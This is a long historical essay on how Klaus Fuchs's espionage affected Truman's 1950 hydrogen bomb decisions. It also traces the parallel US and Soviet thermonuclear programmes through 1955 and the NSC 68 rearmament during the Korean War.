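The fear that the Soviets were ahead began with a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946. Teller chaired it, and the participants reviewed the wartime work on the hydrogen bomb and suggested what to do next if the United States decided to build one. According to the Nuclear Museum, they considered both the booster and the much harder task of igniting a large mass of fusion fuel with a relatively small fission explosion. Fuchs attended the conference and stayed at Los Alamos until 15 June.

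In February 1950 American officials reasoned that Fuchs had known nearly everything their own scientists knew about the hydrogen bomb in 1946, and had probably told the Soviets. Los Alamos had made only a small effort on it since then, so if the Soviets had started in earnest in 1946, they could be years ahead. The officials knew that Fuchs could have given the Soviets a starting point, but they had no direct evidence that the Soviets had used it.

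They could not ask him either, because British legal procedure prevented further questioning before his trial. FBI agents did not interview him until May, and until then American intelligence could only speculate that he had been of "great assistance" to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

Two generals on the Military Liaison Committee, Loper and Kenneth Nichols, concluded that the Soviet stockpile and production capacity might be "equal or actually superior to our own", according to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Herbert Loper*. They also thought the Soviets might already be producing a hydrogen bomb. Their maximum estimate was badly wrong, since the Soviet Union still had only a handful of atomic bombs at the end of 1950. But the CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet test had recently proved almost four years too late. After that, officials may have found it safer to overestimate the Soviets,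 and Fuchs's espionage gave them a specific reason to do so.

In January the Joint Chiefs had wanted only experimental models of the hydrogen bomb, but they now supported Johnson in asking for bombs to stockpile. Johnson wrote to Truman that "certain developments, which you and I have discussed" suggested that the Soviets might have made important progress. He asked for "all-out development of hydrogen bombs and means for their production and delivery". The quoted passages do not name Fuchs, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the change to his case, and the timing strongly supports that explanation.

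Oppenheimer questioned the technical basis of the argument. On 27 February he told a joint meeting of State and Defense officials that if the Soviets had made any advance using what Fuchs gave them, "they were marvelous indeed". He knew that the 1946 conference had produced very little that would help anyone build the weapon. By then Johnson and the Joint Chiefs were basing their request for a production programme on information whose value they had not established.

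On 10 March the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy read Fuchs's full confession for the first time, in a closed meeting with the AEC's commissioners. The Ashburton Guardian's *Confession by Fuchs* (1950) reported that McMahon came out "shocked" and said Fuchs had given the Soviets information on the hydrogen bomb. He would not give details. His statement made it much more certain that Fuchs had told the Soviets about the weapon, but did not establish whether the information was any good or whether they had built anything with it. It also came too late to prompt Truman's order, because the report Truman approved that day had been ready the day before.

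### What the March order added

Truman was nearly persuaded when he met Johnson on 28 February, but he first asked the Special Committee for specific recommendations. Lilienthal was no longer a member, having left the AEC in mid-February under a resignation he had offered in November for personal reasons. Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, had opposed the weapon in the autumn, but he and the other commissioners now fully supported the January decision. Robert LeBaron, Smyth and Arneson drafted the committee's report in eight days, much faster than its staff had worked before the January order.

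On their recommendation, Truman declared the hydrogen bomb programme "a matter of the highest urgency". He told the AEC to continue preparing to produce the materials for hydrogen bombs in quantity, and asked it and the Defense Department to recommend how large those preparations should be. The January order had not covered production.

The Special Committee did not think the test programme could go any faster. It expected a test of the thermonuclear process by 1952 and a prototype weapon within three years, and estimated the cost up to the test at about $95 million. But it estimated that if the AEC prepared for production at once, the wait for usable weapons after a successful test would be two years shorter. The risk was that the AEC would be preparing to make materials for a bomb that might never work.

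Truman's advisers had seen in January that a feasibility study could lead almost automatically to production. In a passage that NSC 68 later quoted, they wrote that they had to consider whether starting the study would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" to come. Acheson had dropped his proposal to defer production, so the January order left Truman free to take up the question early. He did so on 10 March, about a month before the review of foreign and military policy was finished.

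McGeorge Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that the secret March order removed any uncertainty about what Truman had decided. The programme still needed scientists and a design. On 27 March the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, cabled the AEC that the programme needed scientific rather than engineering help, and that universities were reluctant to release their best physicists. Early the next year, according to Galison and Bernstein, Gordon Dean acknowledged that the effort at Los Alamos was not "all-out".

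Truman worried that work on the hydrogen bomb would take resources away from atomic bombs, and ordered a study of the production plants. The AEC and the Defense Department reported in May that the plants were generally adequate for the moment, but that the country would need more to avoid later shortages. With Truman's approval, the AEC began planning an expansion, which eventually included the huge Savannah River complex in South Carolina.

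### How much the arrest changed

In his 1987 book *Better a Shield than a Sword*, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews, Teller wrote that Fuchs had "an important influence on the decision to proceed with the hydrogen bomb". Teller treats the January and March orders as one decision. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether Fuchs affected the January order, but say that the revelations "definitely influenced" the March order.

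The best evidence for their view of the March order is the change in the Joint Chiefs' position. In January the Chiefs already knew about the Soviet atomic test and had all the strategic arguments for the hydrogen bomb, but they saw no need for a crash programme. Five weeks later they supported one. The Korean War had not yet begun, and the main change since January was in what they believed Fuchs had told the Soviets.

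But the programme was already likely to grow. Truman had left its scale and pace to the AEC and the Defense Department, whose head, Johnson, had objected to postponing the question of production. The AEC's commissioners no longer opposed the weapon. Galison and Bernstein also point to a pessimistic military study of 10 February on how much a strategic bombing campaign could achieve. They write that the Fuchs case put pressure on Truman but that other factors compelled his decision. The historian David Rosenberg considers such studies central to Truman's decisions. If atomic bombing was likely to achieve less than planners had hoped, a much bigger bomb would have looked more attractive even without the Fuchs case.

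Public opinion does not explain Truman's order, which he kept secret. In a poll at the end of January, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb before trying for an agreement with the Soviet Union, and 45 per cent wanted to seek an agreement first. By March, after the arrest, 68 per cent wanted to seek international control first and 23 per cent did not, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. The two polls may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests that the arrest had created a public demand for a faster programme.

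The arrest did not win over the scientists who opposed the weapon either. On 3 February, as the news was breaking, Bethe, Weisskopf and ten other prominent physicists called for a pledge that the United States would never use a hydrogen bomb first. Eleven days later Bethe told Bradbury that he would no longer even discuss the weapon, unless perhaps war broke out. Teller used the arrest to urge physicists back to the weapons laboratories, and Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of the confession, expecting this to "straighten Bethe out". Bethe agreed to help only after the Korean War had started.

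The arrest therefore mattered most inside the government, where it gave officials who already wanted the weapon an urgent reason to prepare for production. Without it, the order would probably have come later in 1950. NSC 68 reached Truman in April and the Korean War began in June, and either could have given Johnson another chance to ask for the order. A delay of a few months might not have changed the date of the first full test, in November 1952, because there was no workable design until 1951, though it could have delayed the supply of materials for later weapons.

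### The effect on cooperation with Britain

The arrest did more immediate damage to the atomic talks with Britain and Canada, which the governments then suspended. The talks had grown out of the discussions that angered senators in July 1949, and were meant to bring the three countries' atomic work closer together. Arneson thought their suspension was the clearest effect of the affair, and wrote that it ended joint efforts to expand atomic cooperation "for the foreseeable future".

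*What's the Context?* (2020), by the UK Government's official historians, judges the damage less severe. It says that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation and that the wider alliance, including its intelligence side, remained sound. The two governments were also quarrelling over China, since Britain had recognised the new communist government in January while Washington still backed the Nationalists. American complaints about British security were weaker because there had been spies among the Americans too.

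Arneson was writing about the attempt to extend cooperation, which stopped, while the historians were describing existing cooperation, some of which continued. For example, the Americans kept giving the British samples of debris from Soviet tests, and Bethe recalled that they shared these with no one else.

It is harder to say how much Britain lost because of Fuchs. The Atomic Energy Act already restricted what the Americans could share, and Hickenlooper and Millikin had opposed a deal even when they believed the secrets were safe, so any agreement would have been difficult to get through Congress even without the Fuchs case. But Britain had vouched for Fuchs when he joined the wartime project, and opponents of sharing now had a concrete example of the danger.

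Britain had been working on its own bomb since before the talks and carried on without an agreement. Arneson recalled that the Americans tried to arrange for the British to test it in Nevada, but both sides found this too complicated. The British exploded it off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

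## What the stolen hydrogen bomb information was worth, 1946 to 1955

Senator McMahon was right in March 1950 that Fuchs had told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb, but the bomb Fuchs had described would not work. American physicists found this out within months of Truman's order for an all-out programme. Soviet physicists gave up on the same design only at the end of 1953, and by then they had tested a bomb based on their own idea.

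### Why the Classical Super failed

The fuel of the Classical Super was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, with a fission bomb and some tritium at one end to ignite it. The heat was then supposed to spread the burning along the rest of the cylinder. The design would fail if the fuel did not ignite or if the burning died out partway.

When Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, nobody had ruled out either failure. The Los Alamos theorist J. Carson Mark (1974) wrote in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* that the fuel seemed likely to lose energy about as fast as it produced it. A rough estimate could not show whether it would burn, so a proper calculation was needed, and that would take some of the most difficult mathematics anyone had contemplated. Most of those working on the problem still believed some version of the design would work. At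 the end of 1946 the laboratory had only eight theorists, five of whom worked mainly on other things.

Soon after Truman's January order, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the Classical Super would need far more tritium to ignite than Edward Teller had assumed. According to Hirsch and Mathews, producing each kilogram of tritium meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for nearly twelve Nagasaki-type bombs.

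Ulam and Everett's result undermined the economic case for the hydrogen bomb. A bomb that needed about 2 kilograms of tritium, rather than 300 grams, would have cost as much as the thirty atomic bombs it was meant to replace, based on Lee DuBridge's earlier figures.

In the summer of 1950 Ulam and Enrico Fermi studied what would happen if the deuterium did ignite. The burning could spread only if fusion heated the neighbouring fuel faster than the heat escaped. They calculated that the burning probably would not spread unless deuterium nuclei fused two or three times as readily as measurements suggested. More accurate measurements the following year showed that the nuclei fused even less readily than Fermi and Ulam had assumed.

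Fermi and Ulam's calculation was approximate. According to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), John von Neumann reached the same result at the end of 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. As Hirsch and Mathews understood it, a much fuller calculation many years later showed that the burning might just have spread after all. Even so, nobody had found a practical way to start it.

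Hans Bethe later said that Los Alamos could have done the calculations before Truman's decision, because it already had the data. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he said that in January 1950 there had been "no clear technical program" to follow (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The GAC had been right to doubt the design, and had if anything been too optimistic when it gave the weapon a better than even chance of being built within five years. American officials who feared that Fuchs had given the Soviets a lead also assumed that the design he knew was good.

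### Bethe's memorandum and the Teller–Ulam idea

American officials still feared a Soviet lead after the Classical Super was abandoned. In 1952 the Acting Secretary of Defense, William Foster, wrote that the United States had to assume the Russians "may be as far along as we are". On 28 May that year Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, told senior officials that this was unlikely. He wrote that the work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. If the Soviets had started a thermonuclear programme from what Fuchs gave them, he wrote, "it must have led to the same failure".

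By then the Americans had a design that looked likely to work, and Bethe attributed it to a series of accidents. Los Alamos was preparing a test, code-named George, that would burn a small amount of deuterium and tritium. Its designers considered three ways of igniting the fuel and chose one that used radiation from a fission bomb, though many at the laboratory thought another was more promising. This choice led theorists to study how radiation travels and how fusion fuel behaves when compressed. After several months, Teller realised that compression could also help with the main fuel of a hydrogen bomb.

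Ulam was looking for a way to use fissile material more efficiently. In December 1950 he suggested using the explosion of one fission bomb to compress the material in another. Early in 1951 he told Teller that the same method could compress fusion fuel. Teller proposed using the first bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave, and on 9 March they described both methods in a joint report. Compressed fuel does not lose its energy as quickly, so the new design did not need large amounts of tritium. The GAC, which had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, unanimously supported work on the new design in June 1951.

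Bethe thought that nearly any other scientist would have given up after the failures of 1950. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

Teller wrote a rebuttal that August. The National Security Archive published it with other documents from the programme in *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program* (2015). Teller complained that the work had been too slow. He also pointed out that physicists had discussed compression by radiation at the Los Alamos conference of April 1946, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not.

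Teller was right about the origin of the idea. In the spring of 1946 Fuchs and von Neumann proposed using a fission bomb's radiation to heat and compress a small charge of deuterium and tritium, and they applied for a patent on 28 May. Their proposal became the basis of the George test. Bethe was therefore wrong to write that the method had originated outside the hydrogen bomb programme. But Fuchs and von Neumann meant the compressed charge only to ignite the Classical Super, whose long cylinder of deuterium still had to burn without compression. The Americans had the patent application in their files for almost five years before anyone saw how to use radiation to compress the main fuel.

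Teller later claimed that he had found the solution himself by mid-January 1951, before Ulam spoke to him. If so, one of the accidents Bethe described was unnecessary. In 1962, Ulam had already disputed Teller's claim to sole credit.

### What Fuchs gave the Soviets

The most detailed account of the Soviet side comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and later studied the project's documents. Soviet intelligence obtained an outline of the Classical Super in September 1945. On 28 September 1947, Fuchs met the Soviet intelligence officer Alexander Feklisov in London and answered ten questions, the first about the superbomb. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Fuchs said that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved early in 1946 that such a bomb would work, although they had not.

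On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave Feklisov documents that described the bomb much more fully, including the plan to ignite it by radiation. They contained calculations indicating that the small charge would ignite, but it was assumed without calculation that the burning would spread through the main charge.

Stalin received a translation in April and took the documents as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On 10 June his government ordered the laboratory that designed Soviet nuclear weapons to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. It also gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to form a group of theorists under Igor Tamm. One member was the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov, and the order assigned him a separate room to live in.

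Tamm's group was not allowed to see the intelligence. In March 1949 Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, asked officials to let Tamm see the stolen figures on how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. They refused because they did not want "extra" people to know about the documents, but on 27 April they sent Tamm the figures without saying where they came from. An American physics journal had published similar figures twelve days earlier.

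The Soviets also overlooked the most valuable idea in the documents. In December 1950 Khariton reported on the Tube, the Soviet name for the Classical Super. His physicists thought that a shock wave could compress and ignite the small charge, so they made that their main plan. They kept Fuchs's more complicated radiation method in reserve and did not analyse it. According to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*, this is why the Soviet Union did not discover its own version of the Teller–Ulam design before the Americans.

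Theorists at five Soviet institutes contributed to the calculations that ended work on the Tube. The weapons laboratory decided to abandon it in December 1953, about three years after the Americans had reached the same conclusion. Bethe had been right that the design would lead the Soviets to the same failure, but he had not known that Fuchs had also given them the beginnings of the solution.

Hirsch and Mathews call the secrets Fuchs knew "worse than worthless". This is a fair description of the Classical Super, but the Soviet government set up Tamm's group in response to the documents of March 1948, and the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb came from that group.

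### Sakharov's design and the order of February 1950

Tamm's group was supposed to check another team's calculations on the burning of deuterium. While doing this in September and October 1948, Sakharov thought of a different bomb, made of alternating layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium. Neutrons from the fusion would split the uranium, adding to the explosion. His colleagues called the design the Layer Cake. Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, suggested a solid fuel made of lithium and deuterium, which, unlike liquid deuterium, needed no bulky refrigeration.

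Sakharov did not get the idea for his layered bomb from Fuchs. Teller invented a similar bomb, the Alarm Clock, at the end of August 1946, two and a half months after Fuchs left Los Alamos. A Soviet intelligence report of October 1947 mentioned lithium as a fuel, but Ginzburg was not allowed to see such reports.

In June 1949 a conference at the weapons laboratory drew up a research plan for the Tube and the Layer Cake. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, put off any new government decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. Within four days, the committee in charge of Soviet atomic work discussed how to speed up its own programme.

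On 26 February the Soviet government ordered the construction of both bombs and the production of tritium. It gave priority to a Layer Cake with a yield of one megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT, and wanted a smaller model tested in June 1952. Some accounts date the decision to mid-March, but Goncharov describes the resolution of 26 February in detail and mentions no later one that month. Sakharov moved to the weapons laboratory in March, which may have caused the confusion.

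Two days before this resolution, Louis Johnson had asked Truman for all-out development because the Soviets might have made important progress. They had been doing theoretical work for several years, but their government was only now ordering a bomb built. It was responding to Truman's public announcement, since he did not secretly order an all-out programme until 10 March.

Truman's announcement explains when the Soviet government decided to build the hydrogen bomb, which partly supports Oppenheimer's view that the Soviets would build one only if the Americans did. But Stalin would probably have wanted the weapon anyway, because the research was well advanced and the head of the weapons laboratory had already enlarged its hydrogen bomb team in December 1949.

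### The tests of 1952 to 1955

| Date | Test | Yield | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (United States) | 10 megatons | Teller–Ulam design, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | King (United States) | 0.5 megatons | Fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | RDS-6s, or Joe-4 (Soviet Union) | About 0.4 megatons | Layer Cake |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (United States) | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam design with solid fuel |
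| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | Over 1 megaton | Soviet version of the Teller–Ulam design |

The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about whether the bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 was a hydrogen bomb. Pravda's *Soviet Union Announces Their First H-Bomb Detonation* (1953) called it "one of a variety of hydrogen bombs". History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name* reports that an American panel under Bethe examined the debris and disputed the name. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) reports that the panel concluded fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of the energy. The American King test had produced a slightly larger explosion nine months earlier without any fusion.

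The Layer Cake was still a serious weapon. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, note that it was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and that an aircraft could drop it. Mike was 25 times as powerful as the Layer Cake, but it weighed about 82 tons.

Goncharov argues that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States by 1955, and he notes that it dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the Americans did. He had helped design that bomb and was proud of it. But the Soviets tested the Teller–Ulam principle three years after the Americans. They halved the bomb's yield to protect people living nearby, and even at full yield it would have been much less powerful than Bravo.

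### Whether fallout gave away the secret

If Fuchs did not give the Soviets a working design, they may have learned something from the American tests. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the fallout from the Mike test contained evidence of the secret, which was that something had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. Fusion in highly compressed fuel releases so many neutrons in such a small space that heavy nuclei absorb several of them in quick succession and become isotopes not found in nature. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. A good chemist could have inferred the compression from such debris.

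Bethe supported this theory in interviews. He said that Sakharov could easily have drawn the right conclusion from the debris, and that the Soviets would then have needed about three years to build their own bomb. British scientists had also told him in 1960 that the Americans gave them debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that they learned the secret of compression from it.

Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer had worried about this before Mike. Bush had chaired the panel on Joe-1 and knew how much chemists could learn about a bomb from its debris. He urged the government to postpone the test.

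Hirsch and Mathews admit they do not know whether the Soviets learned anything from the fallout. After a Russian physics journal translated their article, the weapon's designers replied in the same journal with *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996), which defended the view that Soviet physicists had found the design themselves. The designers had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates in Goncharov's history support them as far as the Mike test is concerned.

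A month after the Mike test, Beria mistakenly told his scientists that the Americans had tested devices of the same type as the Layer Cake. The Soviets did not need Mike's debris to suggest compression by a fission bomb, because Sakharov had mentioned it in January 1949 and Viktor Davidenko, a colleague at the weapons laboratory, had been urging the theorists to pursue it since before the test. In November 1953, a year after Mike, the government still ordered a larger bomb of Sakharov's single-stage type, which soon proved unpromising.

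In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched a two-stage bomb, but they expected hot gases from the first stage to compress the second. They still did not see that radiation could do it. Debris from the Mike test could have shown them that its fuel had been under great pressure, but not where the pressure came from.

Soviet physicists found the answer in March and April 1954, just after the American Bravo test. News of the explosion spread quickly because its fallout injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists concluded from Bravo's power that the Americans had a practical design for very large bombs. They ruled out the Tube, which they had just abandoned, and a single-stage Layer Cake, which could not be made so powerful. That left a two-stage bomb, and they went back to the problem with much more confidence.

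Goncharov's account is weakest for these two months. He says the work moved too fast for anyone to write reports showing who thought of what, so a contribution from Bravo's debris, or from another spy, would be hard to rule out. A 2008 book claimed that a second Los Alamos spy had given the Soviets the secret. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

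The American tests probably did more than Fuchs to lead the Soviets to a successful design. The best evidence is that the tests helped by showing that such a bomb was possible, which the Soviets could learn without analysing fallout.

### York's counterfactual and its critics

Herbert York had already argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Soviets learned from American success. He thought that if the United States had held back, they would probably not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have had fallout from the Mike test to study or known that a much better design existed. In his worst plausible case, they would have tested one sooner. York also thought the weapon might have been avoided altogether if the delay had lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev could negotiate. He put the chance of this at much less than even,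 but thought it worth some risk.

Goncharov's later evidence supports York in one respect. York assumed that the Soviet programme would have begun just as it did even if Truman had renounced the weapon. Beria was waiting for Truman's announcement, however, so without it the programme might well have started later or more slowly. But Soviet physicists were already working on a two-stage bomb before Bravo and had most of the elements in January 1954. They might have found the last element without an American example, and sooner than York expected.

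The American half of York's argument is more doubtful. He thought a crash programme begun after the Soviet test of August 1953 would have succeeded by April 1956, but Bethe's memorandum implies that nobody could have relied on this. Bethe called the Teller–Ulam idea a matter of inspiration, and thought harder work would probably not have produced it sooner. The idea also grew partly out of preparations for the George test, which was a response to Joe-1 and might not have taken place if Truman had followed the GAC's advice.

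York expected better computers and the continuing work on boosted fission bombs to make up for this. They would have made the calculations easier, but someone would still have had to think of the idea. If it had come several years late, American security would have depended on the stock of atomic bombs and on large fission bombs like King.

Kenneth Ford, who joined the American programme as a graduate student in 1950, disagrees. He later gave up weapons work because of the Vietnam War, but in an essay for the National Security Archive he writes that the world has been safer because the United States built the hydrogen bomb first. Ford trusted the American government with the weapon more than he trusted the Soviet government, so a Soviet lead of even a few years would have worried him. York thought such a lead would matter little as long as the United States could still retaliate. Goncharov's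 dates make a long Soviet lead look less likely, but they do not show what Stalin or his successors would have done with one.

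## Rearmament from NSC 68 to the end of the Korean War

The policy review that Truman ordered on 31 January 1950 produced NSC 68, a secret paper calling for rapid rearmament. American defence spending rose almost fourfold over the next three years, but the rise began only after North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950.

### What NSC 68 recommended

A broad review was already under way when Truman gave the order. On 5 January the National Security Council had called for a report on the country's objectives, commitments and risks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. After 31 January a small group from the State and Defense Departments wrote the report, led by Paul Nitze, who had succeeded George Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning. The group finished on 7 April, and the council circulated the paper a week later.

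Nitze's group relied on a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. The armed services and the AEC agreed with these figures, which appear in the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*. The group called the date when the Soviets would have 200 bombs critical. For planning, it assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs the Soviets sent would reach their targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”* explains that an attack with 200 bombs would therefore land about 100 on the United States, enough to damage the country seriously.

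The group did not think a larger stock of American bombs would remove the danger. The existing stock could deliver a serious blow but probably could not stop the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. If the Soviets believed that a surprise attack could cancel out the American advantage, they might be tempted to strike. NSC 68 warned that two large atomic forces might then become "an incitement to war". The group therefore wanted more atomic bombs, along with much stronger conventional forces, air defences and civil defences.

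NSC 68 predicted that whichever country built the hydrogen bomb first would put more pressure on the other. It recommended stockpiling the weapon if it worked and added significantly to American strength, but said that nobody yet knew enough to judge how to use it in a war. It also rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first, arguing that because American conventional forces were so weak, allies would take such a promise to mean that the United States was abandoning them.

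Nitze's group worked in the two months after Fuchs's arrest, but espionage plays almost no part in its conclusions. NSC 68 lists "serious espionage, subversion and sabotage" among the country's internal dangers, in a passage copied from a policy paper Truman had approved in November 1948. The group wrote in the chapter on atomic weapons that the Russians had "learned the technique" of making them, without mentioning theft. The Fuchs case may have made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem closer, but the day before Truman learned about Fuchs, he had told the group to consider the possibility of such a bomb.

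### Why Truman did not fund it

NSC 68 gave no estimate of the cost and warned only that the build-up would be "costly". Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", so some of its alarm was meant to sell the policy. Truman did not approve it at once but asked for details of the programmes and their cost.

Truman had been holding the military budget down for years. For fiscal 1950, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal had asked for about $18 billion and got $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. In January 1950, more than three months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman still planned to cut total federal spending by $860 million in the next fiscal year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, NSC 68 at first seemed destined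 for obscurity.

Defence purchases fell between the Soviet test and the invasion of South Korea. The Federal Reserve's FRED series *Federal Government Purchases of Goods and Services, National Defense for United States* puts them at an annual rate of $13.7 billion in the third quarter of 1949 and $12.6 billion in the second quarter of 1950. Spending follows decisions by many months, so these figures alone do not show that Truman had ruled out an increase. The January budget is better evidence, because he drew it up knowing about the Soviet bomb. He approved NSC 68's conclusions only at the end of September 1950, three months into the war.

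### Warheads and budgets, 1949 to 1953

The American warhead figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the spending figures from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The Soviet figures are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. The same table puts the American stockpile for 1949 at 235, while the official figure is 170, so its Soviet estimates should be treated as rough.

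| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American defence spending (fiscal year) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | $13.2 billion | 4.9% |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | $13.7 billion | 5.0% |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | $23.6 billion | 7.4% |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | $46.1 billion | 13.2% |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | $52.8 billion | 14.2% |

The CIA's forecast was too high for 1950, but its range for mid-1953, 70 to 135 bombs, includes the later estimate of 120. American officials were more mistaken about the Soviets' ability to deliver their bombs. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence thought Tu-4 bombers could already attack the American Northwest and return home, and could reach targets farther east on one-way flights. Nitze's group believed the Soviets had more than enough bombers to carry their bombs.

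Burr writes that the Air Force estimate "had little to do with the actual situation". The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not start producing them in quantity until 1953. The estimate of 25 warheads for 1951 may include some that were not ready for use, or the two sources may disagree. By either count, the Soviets could not have carried out the attack that Nitze's group feared at any time during the Korean War. Even if they had sent all 120 bombs in 1953, the group's assumption about accuracy implies that only 48 to 72 would have reached their targets.

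Nitze's group had expected the danger to be greatest in 1954, so Soviet weakness in 1951 does not prove its forecast wrong. The CNDP table lists 150 Soviet warheads for 1954, three-quarters of the number the group expected.

### New reactors, new plants and a second laboratory

In May 1950, a month before the invasion, the AEC decided to build two reactors at a new site to make tritium for hydrogen bombs, so that Hanford could keep making plutonium. After the war began, the plan grew to five reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, and a new gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. When the Teller–Ulam design reduced the need for tritium, the Savannah River reactors could make plutonium instead.

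On 1 December 1950, days after Chinese troops had attacked in force in Korea, Truman asked Congress for another $1.05 billion for the AEC. His message (Truman Library, 1950) described a programme that officials had been studying for several months, so the Chinese attack added urgency to plans they had already made. In January 1952 the government approved a further expansion that included a third diffusion complex at Portsmouth, Ohio, and two large reactors at Hanford. The AEC also opened factories for weapon parts, among them Rocky Flats in Colorado, and an assembly plant in Amarillo, Texas.

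Edward Teller wanted a second weapons laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. When he could not persuade the AEC, he took his case to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Defense Department. By late March 1952 he had so many allies that the AEC gave in. The new laboratory opened that September at Livermore, California, as a branch of Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory. Herbert York was its first director.

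Most of this construction came too late to add much to the stockpile during the war. Paducah began enriching uranium in November 1952, and the first production reactor at Savannah River started up in 1953, according to the Savannah River Site. The fissile material for American bombs built from 1950 to 1953 therefore came mainly from plants that already existed or that the AEC had planned before the invasion. More efficient designs also let the AEC build more bombs from the same amount of material. The wartime expansion had its main effect later. By 1956 the United States had 3,692 warheads, and their combined yield was more than a hundred times that of the 1953 stockpile, because many were hydrogen bombs.

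### What caused the growth

The government approved most of the early increases in atomic weapons work before June 1950 and nearly all the increases in general military spending afterwards.

| Approved | Increase | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| April 1949 | New level of bomb production | Plans older than Joe-1 |
| October 1949 | Expansion of production, at about $300 million | Older plans, hastened by Joe-1 |
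| January 1950 | Hydrogen bomb feasibility study | Joe-1 |
| March 1950 | All-out hydrogen bomb programme | Joe-1 and the Fuchs case |
| May 1950 | Two reactors for tritium | The hydrogen bomb programme |
| September 1950 to January 1951 | Large additions to the military budget | The Korean War |
| January 1951 | $1.05 billion more for the AEC | The hydrogen bomb programme and the Korean War |
| January 1952 | Further AEC expansion | The Korean War and military demand for more bombs |

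The plans of 1949 show how much growth was coming anyway. In July, Truman wrote in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)* that the military would soon ask for a substantial increase in production, to be complete by 1956. The new plants would cost at least $300 million to build and add about $60 million a year in running costs. Truman was not convinced, and asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC chairman whether the country needed the increase, how other governments would react to it, and whether cuts elsewhere in defence could pay for it.

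The Soviet test settled the matter, and Truman approved the expansion in October. That month the General Advisory Committee also told the AEC that it was dissatisfied with the scale of production. The stockpile was already growing quickly, from 50 bombs in 1948 to 170 in 1949, a faster rate than in any year of the Korean War. Most of the decisions behind this increase came before the test.

The spy revelations had a much narrower effect. Fuchs's arrest helped bring about the March order, and so probably brought forward the decision to build tritium reactors, but the general military budget did not grow in the months after the arrest.

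The Korean War changed that budget almost immediately. On 1 August Truman (1950), in *Letter to the Speaker Transmitting Supplemental Estimate of Appropriations for Military Assistance*, requested $4 billion to arm other countries. In his December message he asked for $16.8 billion more for American forces, which would bring the fiscal year's total to $41.8 billion. The armed forces had grown in five months from about 1.5 million people to over 2.25 million. Truman justified the request by citing the North Korean and Chinese attacks, and mentioned neither the Soviet bomb nor espionage. The war also changed where the weapons were kept. In July the Joint Chiefs asked the AEC to send the non-nuclear parts of bombs to Britain, so that only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic in an emergency.

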